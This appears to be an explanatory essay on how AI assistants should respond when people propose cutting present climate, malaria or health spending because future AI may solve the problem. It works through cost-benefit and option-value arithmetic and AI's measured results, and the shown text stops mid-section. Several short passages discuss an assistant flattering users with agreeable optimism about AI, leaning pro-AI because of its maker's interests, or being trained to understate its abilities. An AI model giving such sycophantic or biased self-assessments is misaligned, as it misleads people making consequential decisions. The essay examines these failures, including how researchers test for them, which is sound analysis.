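# How AI assistants should answer proposals to leave present problems to future AI

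## The proposal, and why an AI's answer to it is a special case

A deferral proposal is a suggestion to postpone or reduce present work on a problem because the speaker expects later AI to solve it. The problem is usually large and slow, such as climate change, disease or poverty. Officials, donors and ordinary users of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude all make these proposals. To reply well, an assistant has to estimate what future AI systems will be able to do and when, then work out what that means for someone who must decide now. Human experts find both tasks hard. An assistant has the further difficulty that the systems it is forecasting may be its own successors, which the company that made it hopes to sell.

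### Schmidt's bet and Huang's advice

Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, gave one version of the argument at a summit on AI and energy in Washington on 1 October 2024. He was asked whether the industry could meet AI's growing demand for power without missing conservation targets. According to TechSpot, Schmidt said that better batteries and power lines would help, but that AI's demand would outweigh those gains. He thought the world would miss its climate goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it", and said he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem" than constrain AI. Business Insider's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt says we should go all in* (2024) presented this in its headline as a call to build data centers, which is a fair reading.

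Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave another version in an interview with Ezra Klein that the New York Times published on 23 September 2026. According to Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026), Huang had no doubt that "we're going to use a lot more fossil fuel" in four or five years. He added that the world has never been better prepared to move to sustainable energy over the coming decade, and that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI". In the same interview he compared AI to surgery, which has to hurt the patient to save him. According to Multiplayer.it's *Jensen Huang*, the reasoning behind the comparison is that AI's demand for electricity will draw investment into new supply, and eventually into cleaner supply.

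Huang described a different mechanism two years earlier. In Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang sees possibilities in AI power use* (2024), he expected less waste on the grid, better carbon capture and better energy materials to offset the growth in electricity use. The two statements are compatible, since he put no date on the offset. But the promise is hard to check because it has stayed much the same while the mechanism has changed.

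Both men were defending the growth of AI against the complaint that it uses too much energy, and neither proposed cutting a climate budget. But a listener needs only one more step to reach a full deferral proposal, which is that there is no reason to pay for insulation and wind farms now if AI is going to fix the climate.

Gary Marcus, a scientist and author who often criticizes the AI industry, raised several objections to the bet in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*. His first was that Schmidt has a large stake in the companies building AI, a potential conflict of interest that the public should take seriously. The facts support him, including some that have emerged since. Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI* identified the host of the summit as the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit. Schmidt co-founded it in 2021, and Fortune (2025)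 described him as its chair and major funder. Blum (2026), in *Google ex-CEO Eric Schmidt jumps into the AI data center business*, reported that by January 2026 Schmidt had entered the data-center business himself, in partnership with an old Texas railroad company turned oil giant. Two months later Schmidt (2026), in *Eric Schmidt*, a commentary he signed as co-founder and chairman of the company Bolt, argued that big technology firms should power their own AI. Huang's financial interest is even clearer. Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* reported that his fortune had grown by nearly $100 billion since the AI boom began.

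A stake in AI is a reason to give someone's claims about it less weight, but it is not evidence that the claims are wrong. Jacobin, a socialist magazine unsympathetic to either man's business, grants that AI's boosters are not necessarily dishonest. It also cites a team of economists without that conflict of interest, led by Nicholas Stern at the London School of Economics, who think AI could improve weather forecasts, make solar and wind power more efficient and help alternative proteins compete.

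Marcus's other arguments do not depend on who Schmidt is. He wrote that almost all of AI's supposed benefits were still promises, and that the general-purpose models using most of the power were the wrong kind of AI for climate work, where specialized systems might do more. He was writing before GPT-5 came out, and his first claim is now too broad. Jacobin itself credits AI with predicting the structures of proteins and beating people on very hard tests. His closing demand holds up better. He argued that before society makes a bet of this size, independent scientists should assess its odds of success and its cost. People who put the question to an AI assistant are asking for a small version of that assessment, but the assistant's independence is in question.

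### Three claims in one breath

A deferral proposal contains three claims, which people tend to run together:

1. **Discovery.** Later models will find a solution, or help people find one.
2. **Deployment.** People will put that solution to use in time.
3. **Cutback.** Present work on the problem should therefore shrink.

Most public optimism is about discovery. Jacobin collects examples. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has wondered whether AI might deliver a perfect battery. Dario Amodei of Anthropic hopes for carbon removal, clean energy technology and lab-grown meat, and the investor Reid Hoffman thinks AI could help the people building fusion power. These hopes are vague, partly because nobody can describe an invention before someone makes it, but one can still put a probability on them.

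A solution also has to be deployed. A fusion plant, for example, can't supply power until a company has raised the money, won the permits and built it. Any of these steps may be the bottleneck, the slowest necessary step, which limits progress however fast the others become. If AI cuts design time from ten years to one but construction still takes twelve, the wait for the plant falls substantially, from twenty-two years to thirteen, but is still long.

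Schmidt thinks the world will miss its climate goals because it is not organized to meet them, although it already has remedies it could use. That premise counts against his proposal, because a remedy that AI discovers will arrive in the same badly organized world. His defenders can answer that a cheap enough technology needs little organizing, because people buy it to save money. That seems right for a better solar panel, but the argument is much weaker for removing carbon dioxide from the air, a service with no natural customer. Even so, Jacobin notes that some climate projections have carbon removal growing a thousandfold within two or three decades.

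A solution helps only if both claims hold, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who thinks discovery is 80% likely, and deployment 50% likely given discovery, should put the chance of a working solution in time at 40%. People who feel confident about AI are often confident about discovery specifically.

Suppose both claims were certain, and everyone knew that an AI-designed vaccine would end malaria in 2036. Children would still catch malaria in 2027, and some would die for lack of a bed net. Buying nets for 2027 would be as good an idea as it was before anyone knew about the vaccine. So cutback does not follow from discovery and deployment.

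The proposal needs a further premise to justify waiting. The premise might be that little harm occurs in the meantime, or that people can undo it afterwards. It might be that the present work would have yielded a net benefit only after the solution came, as with a power station built to last forty years that a better technology overtakes in its tenth. Or it might be that the money would do more good elsewhere. Such conditions sometimes hold, and waiting can then have option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Whether that benefit exceeds the losses from delay has to be calculated case by case.

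Two complications make it harder to defend cutting back present work. The first is that deploying a future solution often depends on that work. A fusion plant would feed its power into the grid that engineers build this decade, and a new vaccine would reach villages through clinics kept open until then. Cutting the work therefore lowers the chance of the rescue that was supposed to justify the cut. The second is moral hazard, which means taking less care because one expects to be rescued from the consequences. Jacobin sees it in a school of climate thinking that holds people can break the climate now and repair it later.

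An assistant should also remember that a budget may be badly spent even if the prospect of future AI is a bad reason to cut it. A program that achieves nothing deserves to be cut whether or not AI ever solves anything.

### A minister, a donor and a patient

What a good answer looks like depends a great deal on who is asking. Three invented askers mark out the range.

An energy minister who has to find savings asks an AI assistant whether she can cut the budget for clean power and grid connections, since AI will probably make clean energy much cheaper within about ten years. Her question is partly sensible, because some of her projects will run for decades and better technology may overtake them. But carbon dioxide emitted during the wait stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, and a program that loses its engineers and suppliers takes years to rebuild. Her decision also binds millions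 of people who never saw the conversation.

Suppose a donor with a fixed sum for fighting malaria asks an AI whether to buy insecticide-treated nets this year or invest the money and give it away once AI has produced something better. He loses nothing by waiting, and his fund may even grow. All the harm from the delay falls on the families who would have slept under the nets, and they have no part in the conversation.

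The third is a person due for bowel cancer screening who dislikes the thought of it and suggests skipping this round, because AI will soon detect cancer from a drop of blood or cure it at any stage. The forecast may be right, but it does nothing about a tumor that is growing this year, and being screened now means one unpleasant afternoon. This person also hopes the assistant will agree. Sycophancy, telling users what they seem to want to hear, is a known fault of language models, and here it would appear as agreeable optimism about AI.

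### When the adviser is an AI

All three could ask a human expert instead, but human experts have interests and blind spots too. When a patient asks a surgeon about surgery, the surgeon is judging his own trade and may profit from the answer. The AI's case is still unusual, mostly because it combines four features.

The assistant is judging its own kind, and it has no record of later models to consult as the surgeon has of past operations. It has to rely on trends, the results of present systems, and whatever attitude towards AI its training left. That attitude might be a pro-AI bias, a tendency to rate AI options above comparable options by more than the facts support. It might equally be a habit of modesty that developers instilled for good reasons and that now also affects its forecasts. Nobody can tell which from a single reply. Researchers look for either tendency with paired prompts,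 two questions that differ in one detail, to measure how that detail changes the answer. For example, they could ask the minister's question twice, once with AI as the expected solution and once with an ordinary engineering program that has the same stated odds.

Marcus's objection to Schmidt applies more strongly to an AI assistant, because the company that profits from faith in later models also decides how the assistant learns to talk about them. Amodei, whose hopes for carbon removal and lab-grown meat appear above, runs the company that trains Claude. Training could favor optimism without anyone intending it, if the people who rate draft answers slightly preferred the hopeful ones. A company worried about its reputation could also train an assistant to understate its abilities.

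The assistant's training data end before the present, often by many months. Other advisers can be out of date too, but few fields change as quickly as AI. A model whose data stopped at the end of 2024 could have learned Marcus's verdict that AI's major breakthroughs had not materialized, but nothing about what AI achieved afterwards. It could also have learned that Huang expected efficiency to offset the growth in power use, without learning that by 2026 he was predicting a lot more fossil fuel. The same gap can therefore lead a model to underestimate AI's abilities and to trust promises about it too much. A web search helps if the assistant realizes it needs one.

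The last feature is reach, because an assistant with a slight lean has the same lean in every conversation, whereas human advisers make different mistakes and some of these cancel out. If a million people asked one model about postponing a screening test, and the way it answered led one in a hundred to put it off, ten thousand people would miss the test. No single transcript would show anything wrong. Marcus complained that a few billionaires should not decide for society how much to bet on AI, and a habit of phrasing in a widely used assistant could settle part of that question without anyone deciding it.

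### Overclaiming and underclaiming

An assistant whose maker profits from optimism about AI should avoid both overclaiming, which is stating more ability for AI than the evidence supports, and underclaiming, which is stating less. Simply being skeptical would replace the first error with the second. If the minister hears too much optimism, she cuts a grid she will need. If she hears too little, she may sign forty-year contracts for equipment that is obsolete in fifteen years, or ignore a forecasting tool that would save money this winter.

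The aim is for the assistant to be calibrated, a word for stated probabilities that match how often things happen: of the claims it gives 70%, about 70% prove true. One can grade this with a proper scoring rule, a way of grading forecasts under which stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. The Brier score is a common example. A forecaster states a probability *p* and pays a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not. Where the evidence supports a probability of *q*, the expected penalty is

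*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster can't control the final term. The other term is zero when *p* equals *q*, and it grows at the same rate whether the forecast is too high or too low. Suppose the evidence gives a 30% chance that some AI-designed treatment reaches patients by 2032. A forecaster who states 30% can expect a penalty of 0.21. One who overclaims by stating 60%, or underclaims by stating 0%, can expect 0.30.

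An assistant can account for the unequal harms of false hope and false gloom in its advice, without changing its forecast. For the person avoiding the screening test, false hope could be fatal, while false gloom means losing an afternoon. One could reasonably object that the assistant should therefore make its forecasts more pessimistic, to be safe. But it can tell this person that AI may well transform cancer detection within ten years and still advise keeping the appointment, because even a high chance of better tests later does little for a cancer that is there now. A more pessimistic forecast could also mislead people for whom false gloom is the greater risk, such as a hospital planner deciding whether to prepare for those same tests.

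## When waiting for better AI is rational: the arithmetic and the arguments

Since the 1970s, economists have studied when it is worth waiting before committing money, and the basic arithmetic is simple. Waiting saves money if the later remedy costs less, but it also allows harm in the meantime that present work would have prevented. Schmidt and Huang quantify neither the savings nor the harm, so an invented case with every number filled in is a useful starting point.

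### A model of waiting

Suppose a problem does *H* dollars of harm a year. A government can act now, at a one-off cost *C*, and permanently remove a share *a* of the harm. Or it can wait *T* years. With probability *p*, AI will by then be able to do the same job for *kC*, where *k* is a fraction such as one tenth. Otherwise, the government does the job then at cost *C*.

Acting now costs *C*. Waiting costs *aHT* in harm that the project would have prevented, plus an expected bill of *pkC* + (1 − *p*)*C*. Leaving interest aside, waiting is cheaper only if

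*p*(1 − *k*)*C* > *aHT*.

Suppose a problem does $100m of harm a year, and a $200m project would remove half of it. If AI could later do the same job for a tenth of the price, waiting would save at most $180m, but each year of delay would allow $50m of harm that the project would have prevented.

| Length of wait | Harm let through | Chance of AI success needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $50m | 28% |
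| 2 years | $100m | 56% |
| 3 years | $150m | 83% |
| 5 years | $250m | no chance is high enough |

Dividing both sides by *aH* gives a rule of thumb. The ratio *C*/(*aH*) is the project's payback period, the time it takes to prevent as much harm as it cost, which is four years here. Waiting is worthwhile only if *T* is shorter than the payback period multiplied by *p*(1 − *k*), and that multiplier can't exceed one. So, interest aside, waiting longer than the payback period is never worthwhile, however good the AI turns out to be. Deferral might be reasonable for a flood barrier that takes thirty years to pay for itself, but not for a vaccination campaign that does so within months.

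The case for waiting is only slightly stronger if later models do a far better job as well as a cheaper one. If an AI remedy would end the problem completely, the government will probably buy it when it arrives, whatever it did before. Waiting can then save at most the whole cost of the present project, $200m instead of $180m, and a five-year wait still allows $250m of harm. The estimate of *H* matters much more. Someone who thinks the problem does half as much harm gets a payback period of eight years, and could wait up to 7.2 years if AI were certain to succeed.

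Interest favors waiting, because money earns a return until someone spends it. For a delay of one year at interest rate *r*, counting the harm at the end of the year, the condition becomes

(*r* + *p*(1 − *k*))*C* > *aH*.

At 5% interest, keeping the $200m for a year earns $10m, which lowers the minimum chance of AI success that justifies the delay from 28% to 22%. A five-year wait is still not worthwhile, even if AI is certain to succeed, because in present value it allows $216m of harm and saves $184m.

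However, much public spending buys no permanent fix and can stop when something better arrives. Suppose the government could remove the same half of the harm for $10m a year, with no commitment beyond the year. Each year's spending would prevent $50m of harm, so the government should pay, whatever the values of *p*, *k* and *T*. Malaria nets are similar, though they last about three years. If there were a 5% chance each year that AI would end malaria, a net's expected useful life would fall from 3 years to 2.85. Even a 30% yearly chance would reduce its value by only about a quarter.

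### The value of keeping a choice open

In the model above, the government always does the work eventually. But in practice, a government that learns more about a project often prefers to drop it, and it can't drop what it has already built. Waiting has option value because it keeps that choice open.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when development is permanent and the value of preserving the land is uncertain. They showed that preservation has an extra value, which they called quasi-option value, if people may learn more before they next have to decide. This value exists even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, analyzed a plan for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that a planner who replaces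 every uncertain quantity with its average will take irreversible steps too often. The same reasoning applies to firms. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, pointed out that firms can't recover most investment spending but can usually delay it until they know more about prices and markets.

An example based on the two-period model in *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) shows how large the effect can be. A minister can spend $100m on a power plant that brings $10m of benefits in the first period. Over the rest of its life, the plant will be worth $150m if AI produces nothing better and $60m if AI does, and she thinks the two equally likely. Building now has an expected net value of 10 + 105 − 100, or $15m, so it passes a standard cost-benefit analysis. But she should wait until she knows what AI has produced, because she can then choose to build only if there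 is nothing better, for an expected gain of half of $50m, or $25m.

Traeger splits that $25m into two parts. The simple option value is the $5m she would gain by building later even if she learned nothing. The other $20m comes from learning and is Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value. His rule is to act now only if the project's net present value exceeds the sum of the two. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck define option value differently, as what the right to postpone adds to a choice between building now and never building. Here it is $10m, because waiting is worth that much more than building now.

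The answer changes if the plant would prevent $30m worth of blackouts in the first period. Building now is then worth $35m, and she should start at once. The two choices are equally good when the first-period benefit is $20m, which is the value of what she would learn by waiting.

The answer also changes if she would learn nothing by waiting. In the original example, waiting would then be worth only $5m and building $15m. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* says that where more information can't resolve the ignorance, "there is nothing to be gained by delay". So a minister who wants to wait for AI should be able to name what she expects to learn by waiting.

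Environmental harm complicates the decision because both the spending and the damage may be irreversible. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes these two effects as working "in opposite directions". If a policy forces power companies to buy equipment they can't resell, that is a reason to wait. If pollution stays in the air for decades, that is a reason to act, because each year of prevention brings an irreversible benefit.

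His simplest model has a result that people who favor early action should know about. The damage from each unit of pollution drifts randomly from year to year, and society can pay once, irrecoverably, to stop emitting. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would have it pay as soon as the present value of the damage it would prevent reaches the cost. Uncertainty raises that threshold by a factor of *γ*/(*γ* − 1), where

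*γ* = ½ − *α*/*σ*² + √[(*α*/*σ*² − ½)² + 2*r*/*σ*²].

*r* is the discount rate, *α* the expected growth of the damage and *σ* its yearly volatility. With a 4% discount rate, no expected growth and 20% volatility, *γ* is 2, so acting is best only once the damage reaches twice the ordinary threshold.

This is a real argument for patience, but it depends on the model's assumptions. One is that damage rises in proportion to the stock of pollution, with no tipping point. Pindyck also reports the economist Charles Kolstad's finding that faster learning justifies lower initial emissions if policy has no sunk cost, but could justify either lower or higher initial emissions if some of the cost is sunk. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, notes that the effect of sunk costs is often the larger one, and has re-examined the question for damage with an avoidable tipping point. An assistant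 would therefore be wrong to tell the minister that irreversible damage is enough to decide the question.

### Harm that accumulates

In the first model, the harm stops growing once the remedy arrives. Carbon dioxide is different because long-term warming depends on the total people have emitted.

The world emits roughly 40 billion tons (Gt) of carbon dioxide a year. If emissions start to fall now and drop steadily to zero over 25 years, the total is half of 40 × 25, or 500 Gt. If they stay flat for ten years while everyone waits for AI and then fall steadily to zero over fifteen, the total is 400 + 300, or 700 Gt. Emissions reach zero in the same year on both paths, but waiting adds 200 Gt (40%), equal to five years of emissions at the present rate.

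If AI made the later fall much faster, as a defender of waiting might argue, the delayed path could match the early path's 500 Gt, but only if the fall took just five years. That would mean replacing most of the world's power stations, vehicles and furnaces in that time. This comparison still unfairly favors waiting, because the world that acted early would have the same AI. After ten years of steady cuts, that world would be emitting 24 Gt a year, and a five-year fall to zero from there would bring its total to 380 Gt.

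Later models might instead help people remove carbon dioxide from the air, which would make a lasting harm repairable. This seems to be the best argument for delay on climate. But the cost of removing the extra 200 Gt counts against waiting, and even at $100 a ton it would be $20 trillion. Removal also wouldn't undo the storms and heat waves that the extra warming had already caused.

Some advocates of early action exaggerate the difference. Dotson (2026), in the Union of Concerned Scientists article *Artificial Intelligence Won't Solve Climate Change*, compares two paths for US emissions. On one, emissions fall rapidly to zero by 2050. On the other, serious cuts begin only at "some future date", when AI might have made something new possible. He writes that acting later leads to "more than 4 times greater CO2 emissions". A steady fall to zero over 25 years produces as much CO2 as twelve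 and a half years at today's rate, and four times that is fifty years' worth. To emit that much, the United States would have to continue at today's rate until the 2070s before cutting emissions to zero all at once.

The fourfold figure is easier to reach if the early path drops steeply at first. With cuts of 15% a year, the early total would be about six and a half years' worth of emissions, and it would then take 26 years of flat emissions to quadruple that total. Dotson calls his scenarios stylized, and he is right that delay adds to the total. But people who propose waiting for AI usually have about ten years in mind, and on the steady path above, a ten-year wait multiplies emissions by 1.4.

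### What to leave to superintelligence

So far we have treated AI as a cheaper way to do one job. But some people expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. In *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?*, Albert (2025) addressed the case for deferral to effective altruists, people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. He argued that anyone who expects superintelligence should ask why they still spend time and money on problems that it will probably solve. A commenter pointed out that, as in the malaria vaccine example, children would die during the wait.

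That reply is the harm term *aHT* in words, and it is enough to answer someone who proposes doing nothing. But Albert wanted people to move their money and time into making AI safe. Answering him requires comparing what the money does in each place, and malaria deaths are only one side of that comparison.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They agree that some work should wait for it, such as the search for new drugs. If AI is about to greatly speed up drug discovery, then paying people to look for drug candidates by hand has limited value, because it affects only the period before the AI arrives and later work will far exceed it. The arithmetic supports them, because a candidate found today helps no patient until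 years of trials are over, so a short delay in the search does almost no harm.

They also expect AI to speed up research less in areas that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. A health ministry that accepted both points would spend less on screening molecules and more on the hospitals and staff that will run clinical trials.

Their conditions against deferring mostly concern timing. Some problems arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, a group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and would then control a later superintelligence. Some opportunities also close early. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now and expect major new agreements on outer space around 2027. The last significant space agreement has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years, so new ones may also be hard to change later. Negotiating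 treaties, building institutions and training people take years, and superintelligence might not speed them up much.

Other deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, but once one country had won, it would have no reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that present work can change when AI help arrives and who gets to use it. For instance, collecting good data on a problem today may make it possible to train a useful system sooner.

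Most of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples concern weapons, political power and space, but the conditions apply equally to the minister's power lines and the donor's nets. They find a few subjects that can mostly wait, including nanotechnology, though they would still like some people to build expertise in these now.

Leaving problems to superintelligence also assumes that they remain unsolved for lack of intelligence. Dotson disputes this for climate change. Solar and wind power are already cheap, and he blames the slow progress on fossil fuel interests and a lack of political will. Similarly, in factory farming, AI might invent a way to grow meat from cells at a fraction of today's price, but companies would still have to build the plants, regulators would have to approve the product and people would have to want it. Meat producers would also use AI to make their farms more profitable and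 defend them politically. Malaria has no comparable lobby, so AI's help there should meet less resistance.

Anyone who says that AI will solve a problem should therefore be able to list the steps from invention to result and explain how AI would help people complete each one. Every added step lowers the chance of success, and four independent steps with an 80% chance each have only a 41% chance of all succeeding. The formula also leaves out the loss of skilled people during a pause, and the AI's solution might need those people.

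All this shows that AI is unlikely to make other work worthless, but not that other work will keep its full value. A more moderate critic might say that AI will cut that value by 50 to 90%. Suppose a program used to return $5 of benefit for every dollar spent, and AI cuts that return by 70%. The program now returns $1.50, so it is still worth doing, but a funder with an alternative that returns $2 should move the money.

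This moderate view is plausible for many projects, and the case for caution about AI's abilities doesn't refute it. But no single percentage fits every project, and AI progress raises the value of some. For example, controls on the ingredients of biological weapons become more valuable once AI has made it easy to learn how to make the weapons.

*Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* (Conrad, 2026) draws a practical conclusion that fits both the bottlenecks and the discount. Conrad funds work on alternatives to meat and sees at least a 50% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilization as a whole, will arrive within one to six years. Conrad suggests funding work on whatever will still cause delays once research is fast, rather than pausing. For example, if AI is going to speed up the science of growing meat from cells, then work on policy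 and regulation is worth more today. Conrad is only about 70% confident in the thesis, but the advice holds up reasonably well even if AI comes late, because the products will still need approval.

### Donors with a fixed fund

The malaria donor from the previous section has a better argument for waiting than the minister, because his money can grow and he can spend it only once. Suppose that saving a life costs $5,000 today, that his fund earns 5% a year, and that there is a 30% chance AI will have cut the cost to $500 in ten years. If he waits, each $5,000 will save about six lives on average instead of one. It is not enough to object that children will die in the meantime, since he can answer that he will save more children later.

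It might fail because his money may no longer be needed. If saving a life cost $500 in a world that AI had made much richer, governments and other donors would probably have paid for it already. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving applies this reasoning on a large scale in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). GiveWell is a nonprofit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. In July 2026, Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion.

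Coefficient's main reason for giving more now was that it expects much more money from other donors in the coming years, so it wants to fill the best gaps while they are still cheap and help charities grow. AI was a secondary reason. Coefficient expects that transformative AI, if people manage it safely, could make the world vastly richer and reduce the need for aid, so a donor with a fixed health budget should spend it faster. Coefficient, one of the largest donors to believe in powerful AI, therefore gave more now partly because of the same belief that proponents of deferral cite as a reason to wait. It admits that the future money depends on volatile assets and may never come. It also treats the wider question as open, and Mousa, a program officer there, has invited research proposals on what transformative AI should mean for global health work.

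The expected arrival of AI also affects what a donor should fund. Cook (2022), in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*, separates help that works at once and then stops, such as pain relief, from help that brings benefits over many years, such as schooling. If AI will soon make everyone rich, or kill everyone, the later benefits of schooling are worth little. Under Cook's model, donors should therefore shift money towards quick help as the expected date gets closer, and spend faster overall. He endorses the conclusions only weakly and warns that the model is sensitive to its inputs.

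GiveWell has faced the same question in setting its discount rate, the yearly percentage by which it marks down future benefits. The rate was 4% in 2022, but OscarD (2022), in *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, noted that only 1.4 percentage points of this covered the chance that some upheaval would prevent the benefits. Forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2040, which works out at 3.8% a year. A survey of 738 experts with a median date of 2059 implied 1.9%. OscarD calculated that a total rate of 5% would cut the estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming charities by 19%, and 7% would cut it by about 45%.

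Deworming loses so much estimated value at a higher discount rate because GiveWell expects most of its benefit to come as higher earnings decades after treatment. Raising the rate from 4% to 7% cuts the value of a benefit that arrives in thirty years by 57%, but cuts one that arrives in two years by only about 5%. The choice of rate therefore hardly changes the estimated value of bed nets. SoGive reviewed GiveWell's discount rates and recommended a modest rise to 4.8%, mainly because of catastrophic risks.

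A commenter on OscarD's post raised two good objections. Transformative AI might take years to affect the poorest countries, so the benefits of present aid could continue long after the AI arrives. And if AI lets people live longer and better lives, saving a child today is worth more than GiveWell assumes. OscarD accepted that a slow spread of AI would weaken his conclusion. So GiveWell may undervalue programs that save lives, unless one expects AI to kill people.

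For donors who fund AI safety, an earlier expected date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) also tends to favor earlier spending. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a toy model in which the best plan depends on the median date for AGI. If the median is about 2050, a donor should spend at most 3% of the fund a year. If it is ten years away, the figure rises to 5% a year for the first decade. If it is a hundred years away, the donor should spend nothing for fifty years.

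Some people draw the opposite conclusion and would save money to spend when AI takes off. In the discussion of *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, one contributor suggests that returns to capital could rise sharply after AGI while billions of people lose their jobs, so a donor who had saved could help far more of them. A donor might also hope to hire millions of AI workers to do research that only a few humans can do today.

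The weakness in this plan is that other donors will have larger funds too. People whose wealth is already in AI companies will gain at least as much from the same boom, and some of them plan to give. If a donor supplies a tenth of a cause's money today, and their fund grows tenfold while the total grows a hundredfold, they will supply only a hundredth. New charities also need years to hire people and find out what works, so money given now makes later money more useful. Saving everything looks like a mistake for most donors, though saving a part makes sense for those who can say what they would buy with it and why other donors would not.

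### Planning without a date

All these calculations depend on when AI arrives, and nobody has a reliable date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of choosing between early and late ones. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI soon, gives an 80% interval from 2027 to beyond 2050 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

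Ord warns against two responses to this uncertainty. One is to pick whichever date one likes and treat it as certain, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as before. The energy minister could make this mistake in either direction. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear up. Ord thinks that is very unlikely to happen until the events are upon us, in which case waiting teaches little and has little option value. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, adds a related error: "Treating 'we don't know' as permission to carry on as usual".

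He also shows that most projects lose little of their value under a broad forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. A new book needs about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it will still be their best about half the time after they allow for AI.

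The same one-in-five chance, spread evenly over the five years, is about 4.4% a year. For the $200m project at the start of this section, waiting a year would then save about $8m on average through AI and $10m in interest, but it would allow $50m of harm, so the government should clearly act now.

A project that also costs $200m but prevents only $15m of harm a year is a good investment by ordinary standards, since at 5% interest a permanent benefit of $15m a year is worth $300m. Yet waiting a year still saves $18m and loses only $15m, so the government does better to wait. That result assumes that transformative AI would bring the cheap remedy at once. If there is only an even chance of that, the saving falls to about $14m, and the government should start now.

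## What AI has delivered so far for climate, health and poverty

AI's most striking achievements so far are in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. A month earlier, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

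An assistant that tells people AI can't do original research is therefore badly out of date. But mathematics is also the field where discoveries need the least work to deliver. Once a computer has checked a proof, nobody has to build it, license it or persuade people to use it. Climate, health and poverty mostly lack that advantage, so it matters whether the slow step is finding a remedy or getting it to people. It also matters whether a figure is a measured field result or a projection that depends on assumptions about what people will adopt.

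### Climate: what people have measured

The best field evidence comes from a trial on contrails, the white trails that form when water vapor freezes onto soot from aircraft engines. At night they trap heat, and they cause a large part of aviation's warming. Sankar, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance*, tested whether an AI forecast of where contrails will form could help American Airlines avoid them. From January to May 2025, they randomly assigned routes from the United States to Europe to a treatment or control group, and reshuffled them every two or three weeks. If the forecast warming from a treatment flight was high enough, the planning software offered the dispatcher an extra route that avoided the worst contrail-forming air. An automated system later matched satellite images of contrails to individual flights.

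On the 112 flights that flew such a route as planned, the contrail rate was 62% lower than in the control group, with no significant difference in fuel use. But across all 1,232 flights in the treatment group, the rate was only 11.6% lower (95% confidence interval 2% to 20%). Dispatchers had released the contrail-avoiding plan for just 190 of those flights, and about 40% of the 190 did not fly it as planned.

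The researchers call this low uptake a primary bottleneck. Participation was voluntary, and dispatchers said they took part less when they were busy. They also disliked mid-flight climbs and descents. The software's usual tools for fitting flights into the Atlantic track system did not work with the new plans. The 62% figure may be somewhat too high, since the flights that followed the plan could have had easier weather. When the team compared those flights with the routes the software would otherwise have chosen, the expected reduction was 49%.

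Uptake mattered more than the quality of the forecast. Dispatchers released the plans for only about 15% of flights, so at that rate even a perfect forecast could have prevented only about 15% of the contrails. With full uptake, the existing forecast might have prevented half.

AI has also helped cut methane emissions, though the evidence for this is weaker. The UN Environment Programme uses AI to spot large leaks from oil and gas sites in satellite data, then alerts governments and companies, but people still have to fix each leak. According to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), the resulting repairs have had a climate benefit comparable to removing the yearly emissions of almost 24 million cars. At about 4.5 tons of carbon dioxide per car, that is a little over 100 million tons, or about 0.25% of annual global emissions. This is a real gain, but the figure comes from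 the program's own accounts, without a control group, and nobody can say how many of the leaks analysts would have found without AI.

### Climate: what people project

The projections are far larger than what AI has delivered so far. In *Green and intelligent* (npj Climate Action, 2025), Stern, Romani and colleagues estimated how much AI could cut emissions by 2035 in three sectors that produce nearly half of the world's greenhouse gases.

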